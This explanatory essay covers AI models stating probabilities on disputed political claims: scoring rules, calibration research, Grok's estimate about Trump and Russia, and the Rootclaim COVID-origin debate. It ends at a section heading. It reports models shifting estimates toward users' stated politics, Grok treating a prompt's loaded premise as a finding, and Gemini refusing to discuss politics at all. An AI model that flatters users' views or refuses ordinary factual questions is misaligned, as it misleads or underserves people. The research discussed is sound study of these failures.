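# Stating probabilities on politically disputed factual claims: should AI models do it, and how?

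## What it means to state a probability, and how one is checked

Many political disputes turn partly on facts that nobody knows for certain, such as whether a law cut deaths, whether crime fell, or how a pandemic began. A contested empirical claim is a factual claim that political camps disagree about and that evidence could in principle support or undermine. People now ask AI models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, about such claims.

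A model asked "Did this law reduce crime?" can give a single probability ("about 70% likely") or hedge in words ("it probably did"). It can give a range, either of probabilities ("between 50% and 80%") or of effects ("burglaries fell by 2% to 9%"). It can also lay out the evidence and give no estimate.

The main argument for numbers is accountability. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a pundit who says something "could" happen can take credit if it does and avoid blame if it doesn't. Saying 70% leaves a record that others can score. Defenders of words reply that words are more natural, are easier for some readers, and don't suggest more precision than the evidence has. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, a paper on climate communication, sets out both positions. A range is a compromise, since it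 uses numbers but shows how imprecise the evidence is.

The case for giving no estimate is that an AI model talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could shift the views of a whole society. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues raise this worry in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document that the AI company Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models. They still ask for calibrated uncertainty, even where that conflicts with the position of an official body, and they call deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

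A probability applies only to the factual part of the dispute. Evidence can help establish whether burglaries fell because of the law, but whether the fall was worth the money, the prison terms or the lost freedom depends on what people value. Even for the factual part, a probability doesn't mean much unless the claim specifies which crimes and what period it covers, and compares the result with what would have happened without the law.

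### Scoring a stated probability

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. A sensible starting point is the base rate, which is how often something happens in comparable cases. If researchers had studied forty similar laws and found that ten reduced crime, the base rate would be 25%. Someone who knew nothing else about another such law should start at 25% and adjust up or down as they learn its details. Choosing which cases are comparable takes judgment, and supporters and opponents of a law will probably choose different ones.

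A single stated probability is hard to fault. If a forecaster gives a claim a 70% probability, it should still turn out false about three times in ten. Checking a forecaster therefore requires many claims. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true, so that about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability are true. Calibration can be checked only on claims that resolve, meaning that an agreed source settles them as true or false, and many claims about the effects of laws never resolve.

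The Brier score turns the record into one figure. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten claims and seven turn out true. Each true claim adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and each false one adds (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49, so the score is

(7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

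Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25 on any set of claims, because the gap is always 0.5. A score of 0.21 is only a little better. Ten claims also provide little evidence about a forecaster, because even if each had a 50% chance of coming true, seven or more would do so about one time in six.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the credence they hold. Suppose a forecaster believes a claim is 70% likely to be true and reports a probability q. Her expected score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which equals 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². Lower scores are better, so she does best by reporting 0.7. On political topics she can be tempted to exaggerate to 90% or to choose 50% because it looks safe, but either would worsen her expected score by 0.04. Other scores can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference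 between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), rather than its square, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing true claims from false ones. If 70 of 100 claims are true, a forecaster who gives every claim 70% is perfectly calibrated, but his figures don't show which claims are more likely to be true. Suppose a second forecaster gives 90% to fifty of the claims, of which 45 are true, and 50% to the other fifty, of which 25 are true. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.17 and his is 0.21, where lower is better, because she has separated the more likely claims from the less likely ones. A model that gave roughly the same cautious figure for every disputed law could pass a calibration test the way the first forecaster does.

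### Getting a number out of a language model

A human forecaster states a probability directly, but there are at least three ways to get one from a language model. Keeling and Street (2024) examine the problems with each in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To write, it draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

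One can ask the model how likely it is that the law reduced crime, and take the "70%" it writes as its credence. One can give it the sentence "This law reduced crime. True or false?" and read off the probability it computes for "True" before it writes anything. Or one can ask it a hundred times whether the law reduced crime and count how often it answers yes.

The probability a model states can differ from the share of its repeated answers that are yes, because the two measure different things. The stated number is randomly drawn text, so a model that says 70% once may say 60% on a second try. Counting answers can also make a model look more confident than its stated probability. A person who is 70% sure a claim is true, and who always answers yes-or-no questions with their best guess, will say yes every time. A model that behaved like this would look certain if we counted its answers, even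 though it stated a probability of 70%.

The count also depends on a setting called temperature, which the user controls. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. If "yes" gets 70% and "no" 30% at a temperature of 1, then "yes" gets about 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 60% at a temperature of 2, even though the model itself has not changed. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the full range of tokens at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training. This removes the distortion, but they add that nobody has yet given a good reason why the spread of answers should track a credence.

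A more basic problem is that token probabilities attach to words, while a credence attaches to a claim. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm, so their probabilities need adding together. Some probability goes to irrelevant words, so perhaps one should divide by the total for all the yes-words and no-words, but that leaves out real answers such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure". Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "yes" and a 12% chance of "probably" into a single figure. This is a minor problem for their own example, whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but a worse one for the question about the law, where "probably" may deserve most of the weight. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

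### Whether there is a belief behind the number

Keeling and Street, of Google Research, also ask whether models have credences. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally, because those researchers want models that are honest about their own confidence and wouldn't be satisfied with a model that merely imitated a well-calibrated person.

Keeling and Street conclude, roughly, that the case for such credences is plausible but inconclusive. Credences might best explain what models can do. A model that moves around a simulated space by text commands and then describes the layout may have internal states of greater and lesser confidence about what is where. But it may instead have picked up statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task. Probes offer somewhat better evidence. These are small separate networks that learn to predict, from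 a model's internal activity, whether the sentence it is processing is true, and they do better than chance. The activity therefore contains information about truth, but that information need not take the form of a belief, and a belief need not come in degrees, as a credence must. Keeling and Street set aside models' own reports of confidence, because training on human text would teach a model to produce them whether or not it had credences.

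Whether a model has any confidence behind the probability it states matters very little for scoring. The Brier score requires only a stated number and an outcome, and numbers from a spreadsheet can be well calibrated. The question matters more for honesty, because Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has, and that standard only makes sense if Claude has some confidence to convey.

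### What tests of calibration have found

The most encouraging results come from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025). The team drew fifty answers to each question from a model, grouped those that meant the same thing ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated in nearly every case as long as they answered straight away. When the largest group held 70% of the answers, it was right about 70% of the time. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

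Their explanation relies on proper scoring. Base models learn by minimising a penalty called cross-entropy, which is another proper scoring rule. A model that put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time could reduce its penalty by lowering those probabilities, and training tends to find such easy improvements. Later stages of training often reward the answers people prefer instead, and after those stages calibration was often poor, mostly because the models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the one with preference training was badly calibrated, while the base version and one trained only on example answers did better. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on the mathematics questions. Public chatbots have usually had training beyond the base stage, and many reason before answering. The results are also limited to questions with known answers.

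*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) uses "calibrated" in another sense, to mean that a model's token probabilities match the chances implied by the prompt. The prompt described a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model had to finish a sentence about the colour somebody drew. OpenAI's gpt-4o put 99.7% on red, when the correct probability was about 50%. A crude rule that always puts 70% on the more numerous option beat all twelve models, both on the marbles and on similar word problems. The order and names of the colours also affected the results.

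All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are old. The marble test is good evidence against reading token probabilities as credences, but weaker evidence about the probabilities that models state. A model that puts 99.7% on the token "red" might give a different number when asked for the chance of red. Forecasting tournaments test stated probabilities more directly.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

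With this much doubt about the numbers, a verbal hedge can look like the modest choice. The trouble is that readers turn the word back into a number, and they don't turn it into the same one. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran an online quiz, which Kucharski describes in *CAPphrase*, where people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the answers of 5,174 participants. Some of them:

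| Phrase | Median reading | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| May happen | 40% | 20–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |

Readers disagreed most about "realistic possibility", although British officials define it as a 40–50% chance, as Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. They agreed much more about "likely", and in *Perception of Probability Words*, a survey of 123 people, the middle half of readers put it between 65% and 75%. Still, at least one in ten of Kucharski's participants read it as 60% or less, and at least one in ten as 85% or more. If a claim about a disputed law is called "likely", some readers may therefore think it is only a bit better than a coin flip, while others think it is close to settled.

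Official glossaries haven't fixed this. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three, in which "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO. People also don't always use the glossaries they know. A test found that NATO officers ignored the scale that the CIA analyst Sherman Kent had proposed in 1964, even though they were familiar with it. According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers take high probabilities to be lower than intended and low ones to be higher, and researchers unanimously criticise the use of verbal expressions on their own. People's readings of the climate panel's phrases also vary with their ideology and their views on climate change, so people on different sides of a political question will probably read the same phrase differently.

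Language models can also treat the same hedge differently depending on the claim it is attached to. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) asked ten models how confident a speaker is when they call something "likely" or "doubtful". Most models read the words much as people do, but the six best models' estimates fell by 7 points on average when the speaker's statement was false, a much larger shift than people showed. In the paper's example from June 2024, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages, both reporting that scientists thought a claim "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccines and autism. It changed the strength of the original hedge without noting the change, though one may well prefer its headlines given the facts.

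Even so, people commonly prefer words to numbers, as Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) observe in *Verbal probabilities*. A simple remedy is to print both, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", one of the formats they tested. In samples from 24 countries, adding numerical ranges to the climate panel's phrases brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

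## Grok's 75–85% estimate about Trump and Russia

In March 2025 EJ Montini, a columnist at the *Arizona Republic*, asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, "What is the likelihood from 1-100 that Trump is a Putin-compromised asset?" He told it to use all public information since 1980 and Trump's "failure to ever say anything negative about Putin" while attacking allies. Grok answered 75–85%, leaning towards the higher end.

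Much of Grok's answer was about money. According to Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot estimates '75-85% likelihood Trump is a Putin-compromised asset'* (2025), Grok wrote that Trump came to rely on funding with ties to Russia and other former Soviet states when he faced bankruptcies in the 1990s and 2000s. It also quoted remarks about Russian money that it attributed to Trump's sons, and cited Trump's refusal to criticise Putin. Al-Sibai (2025), in *Elon's Grok Chatbot Calculates Probability That Trump Is a Russian Asset*, reports that Grok found no "smoking gun" for direct control and suggested that Trump might be a "useful idiot" whose ego and debts made him "unwittingly pliable". Grok described its figure as adjusted for uncertainty and for other explanations, such as naivety or ideological agreement.

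Newsweek then asked Grok the same question several times and got similar answers, though the upper figure once reached 90%. It also asked, without the loaded wording, whether Trump was "a Russian asset". Grok's answer was 85 out of 100, according to Reluctant Rebel's *There's a Strong Chance Trump Is 'Russian Asset'* (2025), a blog post that reprints part of the Newsweek report.

In one informal test, TechIssuesToday, a small technology site, tried Montini's prompt on five other chatbots. ChatGPT gave 60–85%, Meta AI 80–85% and DeepSeek 40 out of 100. Google's Gemini declined to discuss politics. Claude gave no number and called the question too speculative without classified information. Meta AI's first answer echoed press coverage of Grok's estimate, and the writer had to ask again for an independent analysis. Chatbots that search the web can find estimates reported in the news, including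 their own earlier ones, so the same problem may affect Newsweek's repetitions.

The reaction was mostly mockery of Musk, who had called Grok "maximally truth-seeking". Crooks and Liars' *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot* (2025) told Trump's supporters that there were "no takey backsies" on that description. Neither Raw Story nor Al-Sibai reported a response from xAI or Musk. When Grok answered in February that Musk and Trump both deserved the death penalty, however, xAI's engineering chief had called that a "really terrible and bad failure" (Fortune, 2025).

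### Taking the estimate apart

"Putin-compromised asset" has no agreed meaning. It could mean an agent whom Russian intelligence recruited, a man who knows that Russia holds debts or secrets over him, or a man whom Putin finds easy to flatter. Suppose one person gives these possibilities 2%, 13% and 65%, defining them so that they don't overlap, and another gives them 40%, 30% and 10%. Both would report a total of 80%, even though the first thinks Trump is probably just easy to flatter and the second thinks he may well be a recruited agent.

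Grok treated naivety as an alternative explanation, which should lower the estimate, but treated the "useful idiot" story as part of the case for the claim. A president who helps Putin out of naivety fits both descriptions, so it isn't clear whether that possibility should raise or lower the estimate.

Nothing could resolve the claim either. No court or agency has the job of ruling on whether a president is an "asset", and a lack of proof would not persuade people who think the proof is secret. The argument continued a year later, when Senator Whitehouse's office (2026) publicised a speech in which he listed ten actions from Trump's current term that, in his view, helped Putin. Such a list doesn't settle the question, because a supporter can see foreign policy in the same actions that someone who already suspects Trump takes as confirmation. Since nobody can ever score Grok's estimate, Grok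 can't be shown to be wrong, just as a pundit can't when he says only that something "could" be true.

Montini's prompt also supplied evidence, the claim that Trump had never said anything negative about Putin, which a single counterexample would refute. In the answers that Reluctant Rebel reprints, Grok presented this claim as a finding, one of the "three pillars" of its estimate, alongside financial ties and intelligence about Russian intentions. The premise may not have changed the number much, since Grok gave 85 without it, but that was a single query with a differently worded question.

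Grok also showed no calculation. It could have started from a base rate, perhaps the share of national leaders who turned out to be under a foreign power's control, and converted it to odds. It could then have multiplied the odds by a Bayes factor for each piece of evidence, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the base rate were 1% (odds of 1 to 99), reaching 80% (odds of 4 to 1) would take a combined factor of 396. If the three pillars were independent and equally strong, each would need a factor of about 7.

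A factor of seven is a lot to require of each pillar. Russian money would have to be seven times more likely to reach Trump's business if he was compromised than if he was a developer with bad credit who took money where he could find it. Signs that Russia wanted him to win would have to be seven times more likely if he was compromised than if Moscow just preferred his policies. With a higher base rate of 10%, each pillar would need a factor of only about 3.3. People could argue for or against figures like these, but Grok's reported answers include no base rate and no factors, so a reader who thinks 80% is too high can't find the step where they disagree.

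### Narrower claims that could carry a probability

Parts of the question can be rescued by making them more specific. Here are three, with invented thresholds and dates:

- **Money.** "People and firms from Russia and other former Soviet states supplied more than a quarter of the outside money that Trump's companies raised between 2000 and 2015." Company and bank records could settle this if a court or a congressional committee obtained them. The sons' remarks are some evidence for it.
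- **Disclosure.** "By the end of 2035, the US government will publish an intelligence finding that a Russian agency paid Trump or held compromising material on him." This has a date and a source, so a forecaster can be scored on it. But a low probability might only mean that governments keep secrets well.
- **Behaviour.** "Trump publicly criticised Putin by name at least once between January 2017 and March 2025." A search of transcripts could settle this quickly, and if it is true, the premise in Montini's prompt is false.

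None of these addresses Trump's motive, which is what people are arguing about. A model could give a probability for each, explain how they bear on the bigger accusation, and decline to give a figure for the accusation itself. That would be more useful than Gemini's refusal and easier to check than Grok's 80%.

### How far the user can move the number

Even when a claim is well specified, a model's probability for it isn't useful if the number depends on who is asking. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user says or seems to believe. A handful of queries to Grok can't show how strong this tendency is, but several studies have measured it more carefully.

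The most direct evidence on stated probabilities comes from *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), which asked models for percentages on three kinds of question: how an unfinished conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find an action acceptable. None of the questions was about party politics. Each had three versions: one with nobody's opinion, one saying that a named stranger believed a particular answer, and one saying that "I" believed it.

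The comparison with a stranger is needed because an opinion can be evidence. A model that shifts its estimate equally for a stranger and for the user may be treating people's views as evidence, while one that shifts more for the user is probably sycophantic. Atwell and colleagues measured the shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that shifts near 0% or 100% are comparable with shifts near 50%. The last column below shows what each model's average total shift would do to an estimate of 50%.

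| Model | Total shift in log-odds | Shift from stranger to user | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 1.16 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.64 | 0.35 | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 0.29 | 0.20 | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 54% |

Every model moved further toward the user's opinion than toward the stranger's, but for different reasons. GPT-4o mini moved mostly because someone had an opinion, and whose it was made little difference. The two Llama models ignored the stranger or moved slightly away from them, but followed the user. These are small or inexpensive models, and the best current ones may be less easily swayed.

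Did the movement make the answers worse? To find out, the researchers also asked each model for its probability before seeing a piece of evidence, and for how likely that evidence was if the outcome happened and if it didn't. Bayes' rule turns these into the probability the model ought to give afterwards. If a model starts at 40% and rates the evidence 60% likely if the outcome happens and 20% likely if it doesn't, it should end at

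(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 67%.

A model that says 80% instead is 13 points away from what its own numbers imply.

Even without the user's belief, the models made large errors, with a root-mean-square error ranging from about 20 points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral. Adding the user's belief raised or lowered the overall error by at most 6 points. It tended to increase the error when a model had overshot the Bayesian answer in the user's direction, and to reduce it when the model had undershot. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvement as being right for the wrong reason, which seems fair, since a model that moves towards whatever the user believes will sometimes move towards the truth.

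The test's Bayesian answer ignores the user's opinion, so any shift in response to that opinion counts as error or luck, even though the paper accepts that a rational agent would treat an opinion as evidence. Comparing a model's shift for a user's opinion with its shift for a stranger's is therefore the better measure of sycophancy. Training can reduce the extra shift for the user without making the model's answers stable. After the team trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers, the extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a stranger rose from about zero to 0.66.

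In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested two models on 132 yes-or-no questions about political facts. They had ChatGPT generate the questions and checked them. The questions included whether gun controls such as assault weapon bans significantly reduce mass shootings and whether school vouchers improve students' results. Before each question, they inserted one of 8,011 real conversations that other people had had with a chatbot. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (32 billion) put on the tokens "Yes" and "No".

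Both models leaned more towards the liberal answer when the earlier conversation came from a woman rather than a man, or from a Hispanic rather than a White user. They leaned more towards the conservative answer for older users, and for Black users compared with White ones. The average effects of gender and ethnicity were small, roughly 0.1 in log-odds or less, which would move 50% to about 52%. With about a million combinations of conversation and question, even tiny differences become statistically significant. It is also unclear what caused the differences, because many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, and some users may have revealed their politics or identity directly. The results are based on token probabilities rather than probabilities the models stated in their answers.

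### Evidence from political stance

Two newer studies vary the user's politics much more openly, but they measure which side a model takes, so they provide only indirect evidence about probabilities. A model could express more support for gun control when talking to a liberal and still give everyone the same estimate of how many deaths a law prevented.

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and scored each answer on a five-point scale. One treatment changed only politically loaded terms, for example swapping "undocumented migrants" for "illegal immigrants". Answers to the two versions differed by 0.74 points on average. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, switched sides on the issue in 16.9% of question pairs, and closed models did so in 4.2%. Among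 the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

Another treatment is closer to Montini's prompt because it built a political assumption into the question. For instance, a question might describe immigration as a strain on public services or as a source of economic growth. The gap was larger in this treatment, at 1.14 points. Some of it may not reflect a change in the model's position, because a model can consistently agree both that immigration strains services and that it helps growth. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

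They also gave the models short biographies of the user. Describing the user as liberal or conservative moved every model they could analyse towards the user's side. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and as much as 1.48 for Qwen 3.6. Race, gender, age and education had very little effect by comparison. Together with the small effects that Kearney and colleagues found, this suggests that users' stated politics is the main concern.

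In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user's political label from the effect of a user's argument. They showed 13 models a short news item on a policy dilemma and asked for an opinion on it. Each prompt included a political label for the user (such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives"), a first-person argument for one side, both, or neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13 being tested, scored each reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Models that gave way to arguments were not necessarily the ones that gave way to labels, and the two cues together usually moved a model less than the sum of their separate effects. The judges agreed closely on the models' initial positions, but less well on how far the models shifted when both cues were present. A test needs to include both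 cues because a model that resists one could still give way to the other.

None of these four studies tested whether the probability a model states for a politically disputed factual claim changes with the user's politics. Somebody should run that experiment, and it wouldn't be hard.

### A stability test

The test would be to ask for the probability of one precisely worded claim in many separate conversations. The claim might be that a particular law reduced burglaries in its first three years compared with what would have happened without it.

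Some conversations would ask for the probability that the law reduced burglaries, and others for the probability that it didn't. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. If a model gives 70% for the first and 45% for the second, it is biased towards whatever the question proposes. Other versions would swap one camp's loaded terms for the other's. Some users would be liberal, some conservative and some anonymous, and their stated opinions would vary independently of those labels.

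Each version needs repeating because a model's answers vary even when nothing changes. If their standard deviation is 5 points, twenty answers per version estimate each average to within about 2 points either way. A 10-point gap between liberal and conservative users would then be real, but with only one answer per version it could easily be noise.

xAI can also change Grok's estimate through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. According to The Decoder, the *Times* found that xAI had repeatedly tuned the public version on X towards conservative talking points, sometimes after complaints from Musk. Results therefore apply to one version of a model on one date, and a change to the system prompt is a reason to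 repeat the test.

A model that fails this test gives people on different sides different probabilities for the same claim, so its probabilities on that claim shouldn't be trusted. Passing doesn't show that a probability is good, though. A model that answers 50% to everything would pass, and so could a model that is biased in the same direction for every user, as the section on immigration research discusses. Grok's estimate about Trump was fairly stable across the few variations that Newsweek tried, but that doesn't make it a good estimate.

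Some movement is right. If a user pastes in a new evaluation of the law, the probability should change, and even a user's bare opinion can count for something. A shift in log-odds is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, so the figures in the table above can be read as the weight each model gave to "I believe". For Claude Haiku 4.5 the factor was about 1.2, which might be reasonable on a question where people have some relevant knowledge. For the smallest Llama model it was 3.2, which is hard to defend for an unexplained opinion from an unknown user.

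On politically disputed claims, the right factor is usually closer to 1. Suppose 90% of a party's supporters say that a law cut burglaries, and would say so whether or not it did. Hearing it from one more of them is no evidence either way. But if a user says "I compile the county's crime figures, and the police changed their definition of burglary last year", that is evidence, because it is a specific fact that bears on the claim, and the model may be able to check it.

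So the test should hold the evidence fixed and change only the wording and the user's politics. If a prompt adds a new premise, the model can give one probability without the premise and another assuming it is true, and say whether it could confirm the premise. For Montini's question, the model would first have had to check whether Trump had really never criticised Putin.

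## The origin of COVID-19 and the Rootclaim debate

Nobody knows for certain how the COVID-19 pandemic began. The virus may have had a natural origin, meaning that it passed to people from an infected animal, probably at the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan, China. Or it may have leaked from a laboratory, probably the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. Alexander (2024), in *Practically-A-Book Review*, cites polling in which 66% of Americans believed in a lab leak and 16% in a natural origin.

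Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote about a fifteen-hour debate in which two men argued over the origin of COVID-19 with $100,000 at stake. Grok gave no steps for its estimate about Trump, but both debaters and the judges broke their conclusions down into numbers, so readers can find the step where they disagree.

### Updating in odds form

The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The calculation that Grok could have shown uses Bayes' rule in this form:

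odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

Because a Bayes factor is a ratio, evidence that is equally surprising under both hypotheses has a Bayes factor of 1 and should not change anyone's mind, however surprising it is.

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur who sold a fraud-detection company to PayPal for $169 million, founded Rootclaim to apply this rule to disputed questions. One of its analyses asks whether Vladimir Putin has cancer. It starts with the cancer rate among Russian men in their sixties, 14.3%, and reduces it to about 9.5% because of Putin's healthy lifestyle and family history. That is odds of about 1 to 9.5. Putin hasn't disappeared from public view for long periods, which Rootclaim considers four times as likely if he is well. He still has his hair, which halves the odds, but his face has become more swollen, which multiplies them by six. The odds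 are now

(1 / 9.5) × (1 / 4) × (1 / 2) × 6 = about 1 to 13,

or 7%. Further evidence brings the final figure to 14%. The arithmetic is easy, but somebody has to decide that a swollen face deserves a factor of six, and a factor of three would have halved the odds.

### The debate

Wilf offers to bet $100,000 on Rootclaim's conclusions against anyone who disputes them. According to *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*, a post on a personal website, Rootclaim put the probability of a lab leak at 89% before the debate. Peter Miller, who describes himself as a physics student, programmer and mountaineer, took the bet, although $100,000 was a large part of what he owned. He thought a fair judge would side with him 80% of the time, so two judges would both rule against him only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if their verdicts were independent. The verdicts probably weren't independent, since both judges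 would watch the same debate and a bad performance by Miller could lose him both votes.

The two sides agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician who has worked on mathematical virology. Each judge received $5,000 and could rule for either side or declare a draw. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes, and how to combine the evidence. In each session, each side spoke for an hour and a half and then took questions. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the session on genes.

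Both judges ruled for Miller in early 2024. Alexander, who was paid $1,000 to hold the stakes, raised his probability of a natural origin from about 50% to 90%. Wilf was not persuaded, and Rootclaim raised its probability of a lab leak to 94%.

The debaters agreed on much of the evidence. The first officially confirmed patient was a vendor at the Huanan market, as were the next four, and about half of the first forty patients had links to it. The virus also has a furin cleavage site, which helps it infect human airways and which scientists haven't found in any of its close relatives. The site appears as a block of twelve extra genetic letters. In 2018, researchers from Wuhan and the United States had proposed adding such sites to bat coronaviruses, but their grant application was rejected. Both debaters also accepted that Wuhan was an unlikely place for a natural pandemic to start. Wilf put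 the chance at 1.5% and Miller at 3%.

Wilf and Miller did argue over some facts, mainly whether anyone had caught COVID before the market vendors. Wilf pointed to 92 suspicious illnesses from late 2019. Alexander explains in a follow-up post, *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* (2024), that a World Health Organization (WHO) team had picked those 92 out of 76,253 hospital records and then rejected all of them after a closer look. Alexander thought Miller won most such exchanges. Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller knew far more about the subject, but maintained that the inference mattered more than the details.

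### How much the market cluster counts

Miller's main argument was that the first cases clustered at a Wuhan market that sold wild animals. We would expect this if the virus came from an animal. A leaked virus could appear anywhere in the city, and only about 1 in 10,000 residents worked at the market. On this argument, the cluster has a Bayes factor of 10,000 in favour of a natural origin.

Wilf thought the cluster was negligible evidence, and he disputed both probabilities in the ratio. The market had about 10,000 visitors a day, poor ventilation, and cold, wet surfaces where the virus could survive. When China had almost eliminated COVID, several new outbreaks surfaced at seafood markets, including a large one in Beijing, and nobody thinks those came from wild animals. Wilf therefore thought a leaked virus had at least a 1% chance of first surfacing at the Huanan market. He put the chance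 for a natural virus below 3%, because the first SARS virus had mostly reached people through restaurants and other food handlers. Dividing 3% by 1% gives a factor of only 3. Even if we keep Miller's 1 in 10,000 for a leaked virus, using 3% for a natural one reduces the factor to 300.

Miller replied that the later outbreaks began with infected frozen fish, which suggests that markets start outbreaks when infected goods arrive. He also said that cases at the Huanan market had doubled about every 3.5 days, as they did elsewhere, so the virus spread no faster there. Levin (2024), an economist who favours a lab leak, gave this some support in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* by pointing out that Huanan was a wholesale market, where restaurant owners mostly collected their orders and left, and that it didn't look like a typical hotspot. Wilf's 3% also seems low, since Alexander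 found papers from 2004 and 2006 that warned of new viruses from such markets.

Wilf was right that a factor of 10,000 is too high, because even a natural outbreak could have started elsewhere in Wuhan. Alexander reduced it to 500. He divided by four, because he guessed that the market accounted for a quarter of the city's opportunities for infection from wildlife, and then by five in case he was missing something.

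An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the market factor. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and all the other evidence together favours a lab leak by 30 to 1. If the market factor is 10,000, the odds of a natural origin are 10,000 to 30, a probability of 99.7%. If the factor is 10, the odds are 10 to 30, and the probability of a natural origin is 25%.

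The real estimates follow much the same pattern. Alexander collected figures from the debaters, the judges and Daniel Filan, another viewer, and added his own. The table below shows some of them. The last row is a new calculation that replaces each person's factor for the first market cases with Wilf's and keeps their other numbers.

| | Miller | Wilf | Stansifer | Van Treuren | Alexander | Filan |
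|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds for a lab leak | 4 to 1 | 80 to 1 | 128 to 1 | 165 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| First cases at the market: factor for a natural origin | 4,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 333 |
| Inserted furin cleavage site: factor for a lab leak | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 24 |
| Final odds, all evidence | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1, natural | 533 to 1, leak | 1,302 to 1, natural | 285 to 1, natural | 17 to 1, natural | 25 to 1, natural |
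| Chance of a leak with Wilf's market factor | almost 0% | 99.8% | 43% | 64% | 94% | 87% |

The starting odds look surprisingly favourable to a lab leak because they are based on the assumption that the Wuhan institute was already working on a similar virus. Later factors, which the table omits, correct for the doubt about that assumption. Alexander's table lists Miller's market factor as 4,000, lower than the 10,000 he argued for in the debate.

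Wilf and the judges nearly agreed on the furin cleavage site but differed by a factor of 500 or 1,000 on the market. With Wilf's factor for the market, van Treuren, Alexander and Filan would favor a lab leak, and Stansifer would be close to even. With Stansifer's factor, Wilf's 533 to 1 for a lab leak would become roughly 2 to 1 for a natural origin. So anyone who wants to know which side is right would learn most from studying the market evidence. Miller is the exception, because his estimate is so extreme that no single factor could reverse it.

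### The chance that the argument is wrong

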